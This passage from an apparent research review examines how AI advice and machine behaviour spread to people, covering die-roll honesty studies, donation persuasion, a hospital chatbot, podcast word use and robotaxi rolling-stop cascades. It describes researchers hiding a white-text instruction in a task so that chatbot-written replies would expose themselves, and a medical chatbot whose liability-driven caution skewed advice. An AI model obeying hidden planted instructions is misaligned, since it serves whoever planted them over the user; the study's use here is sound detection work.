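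That figure probably overstates the model's influence, because 59.5 per cent of the comparison group, who had only chatted with the model about hobbies and interests, also said they had followed its advice. Some people may also have been advised to do what they were going to do anyway. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is a better guide to what the advice added, although the two groups had received different sorts of advice.

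People reported following advice about health most often (73 per cent) and advice about careers least often (65 per cent). They reported following consequential or time-consuming advice about as often as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. If these reports are roughly right, people follow an assistant's advice on serious matters as well as small ones. But someone who decided to leave her job and then only updated her CV could honestly say she had followed the advice.

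Giving the model personal details about the user raised reported compliance from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was more than personalisation did. The study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a model, but it suggests that experiments with a single conversation could miss how trust builds up.

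### Lying about a die

People have less room to flatter themselves when researchers record what they do instead of asking them. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested how advice affects people's honesty on a task where lying pays. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, up to £3 for a six, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of participants. Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5 across a group, with about 17 per cent sixes.

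Most of the 1,817 participants first read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Some of it came from other people and the rest from GPT-J, an early language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice. The table covers participants who received no advice and those who knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
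|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 21% |
| For honesty, by AI | 4.01 | 22% |
| For honesty, by a person | 3.93 | 19% |
| For dishonesty, by AI | 4.60 | 32% |
| For dishonesty, by a person | 4.59 | 39% |

People lied a little without any encouragement. When the AI's advice favoured lying, the average report rose by 0.61 points, worth about 30 pence, more than doubling its excess over the honest average. Advice in favour of honesty had no detectable effect, even though there was plenty of lying it could have reduced.

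Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference to their average report, which was 4.62 when they were told. Of the 803 people who weren't told and were asked to guess the author, 401 were right, about as many as expected by chance.

The researchers suggest that advice to break a rule can give people who were already tempted a justification, which would explain why only this kind of advice worked. Someone who wants the £3 gains an excuse from reading that everybody rounds up, but advice that honesty matters tells her nothing new. She may also expect others to go easier on her, and Leib and colleagues found in a later experiment on punishment that people did go easier.

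The die-roll experiment is also one of the few to measure how advice affects beliefs about norms. Participants who knew who had written their advice rated, from 0 to 100, how common it was to report a higher number than one had rolled (the descriptive norm) and how appropriate it was (the injunctive norm). Those who had read dishonest advice gave ratings of 76 and 34, compared with 67 and 26 after honest advice. Advice shifted both ratings by a similar amount, but most people still thought lying about the die was wrong.

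People who thought lying was common reported higher rolls, while beliefs about whether it was appropriate made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the other beliefs. This fits Bicchieri's claim that people follow a norm only while they expect others to. However, participants answered these questions after reporting their roll, so those who had just lied for money had a motive to believe that most people would.

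### Giving money away

Maier's team used a different temptation, keeping money that could go to charity. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be due to chance. Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that human advice had no effect. The evidence that AI advice had no effect was weak (a Bayes factor of about 2.4 in favour of no effect), so a modest drop in giving remains possible.

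Participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. If the researchers had asked only how convincing the advice was, they would have concluded that the AI had more influence.

The advice may have had little effect on people's decisions because it mostly agreed with what they already wanted. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The amount each participant had said they preferred before the chat strongly predicted their final decision. Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble the human advisers by adapting to what the user wanted.

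AI models instructed to raise donations can get people to give more. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, mainly by explaining what a donation would achieve. It raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Eighteen professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, raised it by 7 pence. When participants faced a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

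The two donation experiments differ in the stakes as well as the instructions. People may be harder to persuade when they imagine giving away half of £97 than when they give away 21 pence. But the instructions probably explain more of the difference in results, because a model that follows each user's lead cannot shift the average much, while one that argues for the same answer in every conversation can.

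This also complicates the explanation for the die-roll results. If advice only worked by excusing what people already wanted to do, it could not have persuaded them to give money away. Perhaps the honest advice failed because it was short and contained nothing new, while Claude could describe results that people had not thought about and answer their objections.

Temptation, or at least prior inclination, plays a larger role in a related project. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

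Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Those who had not supported it changed their opinions more but were less likely to act. Filling a conversation with information was among the best ways to change opinions. It was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a version of the model changed opinions and how many signatures it got. They could compare only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, and all eight did fairly well at getting signatures, so they could have missed a weak relationship. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat Lyu's moral scores, or anyone else's, as a forecast of behaviour. A chatbot could get a woman to tell a white lie without changing her opinion of white lies,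 if she had no objection to them to begin with.

### Advice with a built-in direction

In ordinary use, nobody tells an assistant to persuade its user. A field experiment at a large public hospital in China suggests that assistants can still change what people do, rather than mostly adapting to them as ChatGPT did in Maier's experiment.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave some patients free access to a chatbot before their appointments and compared them with other patients of the same doctors. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. When the chatbot mentioned a medicine, it usually added a warning (91 per cent of the time for traditional Chinese medicine and 88 per cent for antibiotics). When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time.

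The researchers attribute this pattern to developers making their models cautious to avoid legal liability. A company could be sued if its model recommends the wrong drug, but if the model recommends an unnecessary test, the patient or the health system pays for it.

The consultations followed the same pattern. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the patients with access used the chatbot. If the whole effect came from those who used it, using it made a prescription about 27 percentage points less likely.

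Hospital records don't depend on anyone's memory or wish to look good. These records also show that advice to patients can affect what doctors do, since patients can't prescribe for themselves. The effects were mostly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views. Those doctors did not detectably change how they treated patients without the chatbot, and the difference between doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. Patients who had been given access were still slightly more likely to have tests in the following months.

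In the hospital experiment, a developer adopted a general policy for its own protection, every copy of the model applied it, and doctors who had never seen the policy prescribed fewer antibiotics. No one broke a rule, and the reduction may well have been an improvement. If developers trained assistants to smooth over social friction, that preference could spread into people's behaviour in the same way.

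However, people seldom follow advice fully. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investments, with a bonus for good performance. They then saw an AI recommendation for either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio and could change their choices.

The researchers placed every portfolio on a line, with the cautious recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. People who saw the aggressive recommendation chose final portfolios that were on average 0.37 further along the line than those of people who saw the cautious one, or 37 per cent of the gap between the two recommendations. About a fifth of participants did not change their portfolios. Nearly all the others moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

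A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference, much as in the experiments on moral advice. The pension experiment shows how large the influence is when both groups receive advice and only its content differs. A portfolio can move halfway towards a recommendation, but praising the dinner is a yes-or-no choice. For a choice like that, partial influence means that the advice sways a few undecided people.

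### Persuasion is not imitation

Participants in these experiments read a recommendation or an argument and then decided what to do. They had no machine behavior to copy, because neither GPT-J, in the die-rolling experiment, nor Claude, in the experiment on giving away a pound, did the task itself. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of advice, not of demonstration.

Advice and example can still affect the same beliefs. Dishonest advice made participants in the die-roll experiment think lying was more common, and seeing many people lie might do the same. A user has no way to check an assistant's claim about what most people would say, whereas someone who sees a car roll through a stop line learns only what that one car did.

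How far the influence of advice reaches depends on why someone followed it. Suppose an assistant advises a woman to praise a friend's bad dinner, and she does. If it convinced her that her friend's feelings matter more than the truth, she can apply that reason the next time someone shows her an ugly haircut. If she merely deferred to the assistant, she will have to ask it again. If she took its answer as permission to do what she already wanted, she may be quicker to lie in other awkward situations, including some where the assistant would have advised against it.

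The experiments provide little evidence about which of these is common. Lyu's participants seem to have applied a way of reasoning to policies that the chatbot never mentioned, which looks like the first. The finding that people follow advice without reasons looks more like the second, and the die-roll results look like the third. Hardly any studies have tested what participants do in a new situation without the model.

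Leib's task could help separate the effect of advice from that of example. Participants would watch an AI agent roll a die and report the result to earn money for its owner, without giving them any advice. In one version the agent would report truthfully, and in another it would report a two as a six. If people who had watched it cheat then reported higher numbers themselves, they would have imitated it, and researchers could compare this effect with that of written advice. A second private roll a week later, with no AI involved, would show whether either effect lasts.

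The present evidence suggests that an assistant's advice has a fairly small effect on what guests do at the dinner. Someone who asks an assistant what to say to the cook has probably thought of praising the food already, and a model that adapts to its users will tend to agree. The advice matters most to someone who would otherwise have been honest in a kind way. If dinner parties are anything like the die roll, a developer who had the assistant recommend the truth instead might not get many more honest guests. But the result might differ, because guests have no £3 at stake and the assistant could help them find honest words, which the advice in that experiment did not do.

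## Whether copied behaviour spreads beyond the first imitators

Suppose a woman praises a friend's bad dinner because an assistant advised it. A month later she praises another bad dinner without asking the assistant, and her brother, who never uses an assistant, copies her. A machine's behaviour spreads through a community beyond the people who deal with the machine only if it is common both for those people to repeat the behaviour unprompted and for others to copy them.

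Carry-over occurs when an imitator repeats the behaviour where the machine is absent. If a driver rolls through stop lines only when driverless cars are around, most people who see her do it have also seen the cars, and she may stop once the company updates its fleet. Onward copying occurs when people who have seen only her adopt the habit. Without onward copying, the habit ends with her, even if she takes it to many junctions.

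The effect of onward copying depends on how many more people each imitator leads to copy. If N people copy the machine directly and each imitator leads r others to copy on average, the eventual total is

N / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is twice N, as in the earlier example, and if r is 0.9, it is ten times N. If r is 1 or more, the behaviour keeps spreading until it runs out of people willing to copy it. The formula treats everyone as equally easy to sway, although some people copy only once enough others have.

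To show carry-over, researchers have to observe people away from the machine, as they did when children said "bungo" to their parents. Onward copying is harder to show because it requires people who have met an imitator but never the machine, and a comparison group who have met someone who did not imitate it. People in the first group are rare outside a laboratory, since anyone with friends who use ChatGPT has probably read some of its writing too.

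### Words that people picked up from ChatGPT

The largest body of evidence comes from language, because early versions of ChatGPT used some uncommon words more often than people did. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. People soon published far more texts containing such words, but a chatbot may have written them. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted the words themselves.

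Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcasts and academic talks for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended their data to April 2026. They collected 1,407,131 podcast episodes and kept the 824,634 that contained conversation and sounded spontaneous, with hesitations, repetitions and filler words. They also analysed 360,445 academic talks, many of them probably scripted.

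Nobody can observe how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, so the researchers estimated it using a method called synthetic control. They found other words whose popularity had changed in a similar way in the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and combined them into the weighted average that best matched "delve" over that period. Any gap between "delve" and this average after the release was the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

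| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after the release, compared with its control | Use in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% higher | 15% lower |
| Education | 32% higher | 11% lower |
| Business | 31% higher | 30% lower |
| Sample from all categories | 9% higher | 35% lower |

The rise of "delve" is most certain in science and technology podcasts. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 100 other words, none departed from its own control as sharply. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in these podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

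The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues therefore left out close synonyms, which speakers might have dropped in favour of "delve", and words that ChatGPT used unusually often or rarely. They accept that some influence may remain.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23 per cent more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. The 47 per cent rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "realm" and "crucial", which are also thought to be typical of AI, became significantly rarer.

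The two studies' estimates for "delve" are almost the same, but Anderson and colleagues' podcasts contained only about 30 uses of the word before 2022 and 50 afterwards, too few to rule out chance. The studies differ more in how well they can identify the cause. Anderson and colleagues had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and they note that many of these words were already becoming more popular. "Align" may have risen simply because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. Yakura's synthetic controls account for earlier trends because each control had followed the same path as its word until ChatGPT appeared.

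Yakura and colleagues also tested, with 496 people, whether a chatbot's word choices carry over to later speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one word from each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined human player, with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23 per cent of the time if it had used the synonym. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

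This is strong evidence that people can pick up a machine's habits through exposure without noticing, although the test came only minutes later and used a similar task. The podcasts suggest that the effect can last longer and reach ordinary conversation. Neither result shows that people copied the habits from earlier imitators. A podcast host who says "delve" may have learned it from ChatGPT, from a guest, or from an article that ChatGPT helped to write.

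The researchers simulated onward copying among 2,000 speakers, each with about six neighbours. They added a hub, representing a chatbot, that talked to up to a tenth of the speakers and never changed its preferred word. The word also spread among speakers who had no contact with the hub. But the researchers had programmed the speakers to copy their neighbours, so the result shows only what onward copying could do if real people behave that way.

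The later decline in the use of "delve" suggests that such changes can reverse. The word became notorious as a sign of AI writing, which gave speakers a reason to avoid it. OpenAI's models also stopped overusing it, and abstracts edited by GPT-5 contain it less often than the originals did. Similarly, a company that corrected how its self-driving cars behave might hope that people who had copied the old behaviour would stop.

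However, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common in speech, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's old favourites. Rolling stops may persist too, because people watching a driver can't tell that she learned the habit from a machine, so she doesn't risk the embarrassment that comes with saying "delve".

### Harsh words practised on a chatbot

Using a machine can also change how people treat each other even when they haven't copied it. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American supervisors to use ChatGPT to write a public statement about a toy that had led to health complaints and to get advice on an ethical dilemma. They told some to praise its answers, some to blame it and say it should be ashamed, some to express anger and some to stay neutral. Participants then answered an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate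 who had forgotten to test a product before its release.

The researchers wanted participants to write these replies themselves, so they hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious". They discarded the 19 replies that contained it, because the word suggested that a chatbot had written them. Two people rated the remaining 151 emails without knowing what each writer had done earlier.

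| Tone of the email to Jamie, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) | After praising ChatGPT | After blaming ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| Hostile or unfriendly | 1.21 | 2.08 |
| Disappointed | 1.61 | 2.78 |

The writers who had blamed ChatGPT were not imitating it, because it had not been harsh to anyone. They had practised harshness themselves, as instructed, and some of that harshness carried over when they wrote to Jamie. A child who gets used to ordering a speaker about without saying "please" would also be practising rudeness rather than copying it. In both cases the machine accepts rudeness but sets no bad example, so a designer who wanted to prevent the habit would have to change how the machine responds to rudeness.

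Habit could explain this, but participants may also still have been in a bad mood, or may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to keep the same tone. Bernays and colleagues also report significant differences only between blame and praise, not between blame and neutrality, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher to Jamie, or praising it may have made them kinder.

### A strategy that outlived the machines

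*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of onward copying. In a puzzle, 1,155 people made ten moves through a network of linked nodes, winning or losing points on each link. Players who avoided losses could earn up to 2,000 points, while those who accepted three early losses of 50 reached links worth 400 each and could earn up to 2,650. People dislike losses, so they hardly ever found the second strategy, whereas a learning algorithm found it in about five minutes.

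The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and every later player was human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched that player's moves and repeated them. They knew that some players might be machines but not which. Every network was new, so they had to learn the strategy rather than memorise a route.

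In the 15 groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 groups that began with machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. By then, every player in those 15 groups had learned from a machine, either directly or through a chain of other players. People who had never seen a machine play had learned its strategy from other people.

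Six of the groups that began with machines lost the strategy altogether. In the generation that could learn directly from machines, players in the groups that began with machines scored about 405 points more than players in the all-human groups. Three generations later, the lead had fallen to 229 points.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery has a lasting effect on human behaviour only if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it easily and can see that it works better. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help and could not pass on very complicated ones.

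Drivers discovered the rolling stop long before there were driverless cars, so it fails the first of these conditions. A driverless car could only make it seem acceptable. Nothing in the puzzle was unacceptable to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence about how skills spread than about how norms weaken.

The condition that people can see the benefit is more worrying. In the puzzle, a player's score included her losses, but a driver who rolls through a stop sign saves three seconds every time and rarely sees any harm. On the invented figures used earlier, only one rolled stop in 100,000 injures anyone, so nearly everyone who copies her will see the habit succeed.

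Given a list of scores, 87 per cent of the players chose to learn from the best scorer available. Drivers have no such list and see only whoever happens to be at the junction. In the researchers' simulations, good strategies died out when people could not tell who was doing well. By the same logic, a habit that appeals only because it saves time might spread poorly among drivers who hardly notice the saving.

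### Groups that contain a machine

Once a few people have copied a machine, the next person usually sees both people and machines behaving the same way. The machines add to the pressure on her only if she counts them as part of the group, as with the earlier example of a driver who stops only if 60 per cent of others do.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested this with a game about sharing money. Each group had three people and one bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, whatever each had put in.

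If all four players contribute all their tokens, each ends the round with 150. But each token a player contributes returns only 0.375 of a token to her, so she earns more by keeping it. A player who keeps all her tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs ends the round with 212.5. Tokens were worth money, at 1,500 to the pound.

The 236 people in the final sample contributed more when the rest of their group had contributed more in the previous round. Calling the bot an AI made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. That margin is probably somewhat too narrow, because their analysis treated participants as independent even though they had influenced each other in groups of three.

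The label also made no detectable difference to what participants thought others would or should contribute, or to whether they cooperated afterwards in a single two-person game, supposedly with another member of their group.

The bot's strategy seemed to matter just as little. Some bots gave everything, some gave nothing and some matched the group's average, but participants contributed similar amounts in all three cases. Participants rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, so the bot that gave nothing broke a norm ten times in a row, but they couldn't see this because they learned only the group's total. The analysis also adjusted for the group's total in the previous round, which may have hidden some of the bot's influence, since its tokens were part of that total.

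Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can tell who did what. Traffic sometimes meets this condition. In an earlier simulator study, drivers followed more closely among automated vehicles that they could not identify by colour. Pedestrians at a crossing, however, can see when a delivery robot is the one crossing on red, and they may not count it when they judge what people do there. The experiment was also limited because the bots followed fixed scripts, players could not communicate, and 18.6 per cent of participants doubted what the researchers had told them about the group.

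When people deal with a partner one to one, whether that partner is a machine affects some of their responses but not others. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign means a weaker response to the artificial partner.

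| Response | Difference | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning with the partner, for example by taking advice or matching movements | −0.004 | 22 |
| Relying on the partner when it is risky | −0.02 | 18 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty towards the partner | −0.38 | 8 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | 12 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | 9 |

People adjusted to machines about as much as to other people but were less generous to them. This is compatible with the result of the token game, because anyone who kept her tokens to spite the bot would also have hurt two people. It also fits the earlier finding that people follow robots more for information than to please them.

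The first row is the most relevant to imitation, but it combines several kinds of behaviour, none of which is rule-breaking. The studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed also involved only a person and a partner, so they cannot show whether the behaviour spread to a third party.

Whether people are copying a machine or a person may matter only for the first imitators. Someone who has never seen the robot and follows a neighbour across on red is copying a person, and the crossing studies already show that people do that. It is uncertain how many people copy the robot to begin with, and whether they still cross on red when it is gone.

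### Awards from a bot on Reddit

Outside the laboratory, a machine's influence competes with everything else people are doing. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small kindness from a bot would change how people behaved on Reddit. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions.

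The experiment had nine conditions. In eight, the post's author received a badge worth about a dollar and a short message, either from an apparently human account or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. In the ninth condition, the author received nothing.

None of the awards led people to write more over the next 12 hours. People who won a bot's lottery wrote fewer posts and comments, and fewer words in total, than people who received nothing, but the evidence that winning reduced their writing is weak. The researchers compared eight kinds of award with no award on both measures, so about one of the 16 comparisons would probably look significant by chance. The stronger of the two results has a p-value of 0.009, which rises to 0.07 with the simplest correction for eight comparisons.

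The researchers also looked for effects on other users by counting the votes and replies that recipients' later contributions attracted. Only praise for moral integrity from a human account was followed by more votes than no award, and that result also disappears after correction. An earlier experiment on Reddit found that awards encouraged people to contribute. Its sample was three times as large and split between only two conditions, so the new experiment may have missed a small effect. The earlier experiment also took place before Reddit replaced its award system, so the awards may have lost their appeal since then.

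Oda and colleagues measured how people respond to a reward rather than whether they imitate the giver. The bot gave awards, so a recipient who wrote more would not have been copying it. Imitation would have meant giving an award to somebody else, which the researchers did not measure. Other users could see the badge but not who had given it or why, so they had little chance to learn from the bot's example. The experiment does show that a single contact with a bot may have no lasting effect on people who have plenty else to read.

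### From machine to person to person

None of these studies tracks rule-breaking from a machine to one person and then to another. The strategy passed along the chain in the puzzle experiment was a legitimate way to score points, and using words typical of ChatGPT breaks no rule. The bot that kept its tokens broke a norm, but out of sight. The supervisors who wrote harsh emails after blaming ChatGPT arguably broke a norm too, but they had not learned their harshness from ChatGPT.

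Researchers could fill the gap by adding Brinkmann's generations of participants to the die-rolling test outlined earlier, in which people watch an AI agent report its rolls truthfully or dishonestly. The first person in each chain would watch the agent, then roll and report. The second would watch a recording of the first without hearing about the agent, the third would watch the second, and so on.

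If the third person lied more in chains that began with a dishonest agent than in chains that began with an honest one, the dishonesty would have passed between people who had never seen a machine cheat. Some chains should begin with a dishonest human, to test whether cheating spreads differently when a machine starts it. Giving the last person a different task, such as reporting her own score on a quiz, would test whether the dishonesty carries over to other situations.

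A city that withdrew its delivery robots would provide a rougher test on real streets. Researchers could count how many people crossed on red before the robots arrived, while they were there and a year after they left, and compare the figures with those from a similar city that never had any. If crossing on red stayed high after the robots left, people would be keeping it up without them. Researchers could not tell from the counts alone which pedestrians had copied a robot and which had copied only other people, so they would also have to observe people who moved to the city after the robots left.

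## How to weigh imitation when judging one deviation

A designer has to decide how a car behaves at a stop line even though nobody has measured how often people copy the car. A simple calculation shows how much copying would change that decision and which facts affect it most.

### Counting the copies

Suppose n people see a deviation, and seeing it raises each person's chance of doing the same by q. On average, nq of them copy it. Other people see the copied acts, and each of those leads to r more. The first round of copying therefore produces nq acts, the second nqr, the third nqr², and so on. The total, S, is

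S = nq(1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

Multiplying S by r gives the same series without its first term, so rS = S − nq. Rearranging this gives

S = nq / (1 − r)

This is the earlier formula for onward copying, with nq as the number of people who copy the machine directly and r still below 1. Epidemiologists use it for diseases that people catch from animals and seldom pass on to each other. Mummah, Hoff and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, multiply the number of infections from animals by 1/(1 − R) to get the total, where R is the number of people each patient infects. They also show that R is the share of cases that people catch from other people. Likewise, if r is 0.2, a fifth of the copied acts come from onward copying and the rest from people who copy the machine directly.

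For the car at the stop line, assume that n is 5, q is 0.02 and r is 0.2. Five drivers see the car roll through, and each becomes 2 percentage points more likely to roll through a stop line once. This leads to 0.1 copied rolls directly. Dividing by 1 − r, or 0.8, gives a total of 0.125, which is one extra human violation for every eight rolls by the car. Rolling is then worthwhile only if the net harm of a copied roll is less than eight times the good done by the car's own roll.

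| Assumptions | n | q | r | Extra violations per deviation | Break-even ratio of harm to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 8 |
| More onward copying | 5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Onlookers copy a tenth as often | 5 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 80 |
| The earlier fleet example | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

In the earlier invented figures, each roll saves three seconds, and one human roll in 100,000 injures someone. Suppose the car's own rolls are harmless. In the starting case, the car rolls eight times for each roll by a driver who copies it. Those nine rolls save 27 seconds and carry a one in 100,000 risk of injury, which works out to 750 hours saved per injury. If one in 400 of these injuries killed someone who would have lived another 40 years, the deaths alone would take away about 880 hours of life per injury, so the car should stop. If q is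 0.002, the time saved rises to 6,750 hours per injury, and the decision is much less clear.

Online data give some evidence about r. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein traced how seven things spread from person to person, including news stories on Twitter, a Facebook app and a paid phone service. The average chain contained between 1.1 and 1.4 people, counting the person who started it. The formula puts the average chain at 1/(1 − r), so r was between about 0.1 and 0.3. In 73 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the product, nobody took it up from the first person.

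These figures are only a rough guide to rule-breaking. People choose whether to share a link, whereas a driver shows her habits to whoever is at the junction. On the other hand, four of the seven estimates may be too high, because Goel and colleagues had to assume that anyone who adopted something after a friend did was copying that friend.

When r is this low, designers have more influence than anyone who tries to stop people copying each other. In the starting case, halving q cuts the extra violations from 0.125 to 0.0625, while halving r cuts them only to 0.111. Halving r prevents more violations than halving q only when r is above two thirds, according to Mummah and colleagues' formula.

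### Perfect compliance or the driver it replaces

The calculation so far compares a car that rolls with one that always stops, but human drivers often roll too. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* used cameras and AI to observe more than 49,000 vehicles at 196 places in Colorado. According to the group's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations*, 44.5 per cent of the vehicles at stop signs did not stop properly. The group campaigns for cyclists, its partner was a traffic-camera company, and it chose places where residents had raised safety concerns, so its figure may be high. But when reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* watched more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions, only about 24 per cent stopped fully, while 71 per cent rolled through and 5.5 per cent did not stop at all.

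Suppose a robotaxi rolls through 10 of every 100 stop lines, and the driver it replaces rolled through 45. If each roll leads to 0.125 copied violations, the robotaxi causes 1.25 more copied violations than a car that always stops, but about 4.4 fewer than the human driver. The second comparison assumes that people copy a robotaxi as readily as they copy a person. The robotaxi would be the worse influence only if each of its rolls led to more than 4.5 times as much copying as a human driver's, perhaps because onlookers thought a regulator had approved the robotaxi's rolling stops.

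The right comparison depends on the decision. A city council deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with whatever they would replace, which may be human drivers or buses. An engineer choosing whether the car makes rolling stops or full stops should compare those two options, and human drivers' bad habits don't give her a reason to choose the worse one.

People may also copy a car that stops. Suppose seeing a full stop makes each of the five drivers 1 percentage point more likely to stop once when she would otherwise have rolled. Rolling then sets a bad example and also forgoes this benefit. If good behaviour spreads onward as readily as bad, the difference between rolling and stopping is 5 × 0.03 / 0.8, or about 0.19 violations, and the break-even ratio falls from 8 to a little over 5.

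It is uncertain how readily people copy good behaviour from machines. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review of mixed groups of people and machines, reports that a small share of artificial agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in mathematical models. However, people in cooperation games gain when others cooperate in return, and a driver gets no such reward for stopping. In the earlier die-roll experiment, advice to be honest had no detectable effect, while advice to be dishonest did.

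### Rules that many people already break

A car cannot influence a driver to roll through if that driver would have done so anyway. If the 2-point increase applies only to drivers who would otherwise have stopped, the car can influence about 2.8 of the five onlookers on the Colorado figures, and the break-even ratio rises from 8 to about 14. On the Connecticut figures, it can influence only 1.2 onlookers, and the ratio is about 33. These drivers may also be harder to sway, since they have kept stopping while most people around them roll through.

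In the Colorado study, the violation rate at red lights was 1.7 per cent, so nearly every onlooker still obeys the rule and could start to break it. A robotaxi that ran red lights could do far more damage by example than one that rolled through stop signs, even leaving aside the danger of a crash.

Bicycle Colorado argues that widespread disregard for stop signs teaches drivers that traffic laws are optional. If so, a rolling stop could weaken compliance with other rules even if it changes nobody's behaviour at stop signs. The study observed each place for only half an hour, so it can't show whether this happens over time. But drivers ignored stop signs about 26 times as often as red lights, which suggests that they treat the two rules fairly separately.

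### Thresholds and tipping points

The formula also assumes that every deviation has the same small effect. If people join in only once enough others have, a single deviation may change nothing or a great deal.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. This almost identical crowd produces one rioter instead of 100.

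The same could happen at a crossing. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed a similar model at about the same time, included jaywalking among its applications, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. Suppose 100 pedestrians with thresholds from 1 to 100 are waiting at a red light because nobody is willing to go first. A delivery robot crosses. If the person with a threshold of 1 counts the robot as a pedestrian, she follows, and the rest go after her one by one. Otherwise, everyone stays put. When the whole crowd crosses, each person brings in exactly one more, so r is 1 and the formula gives no finite answer.

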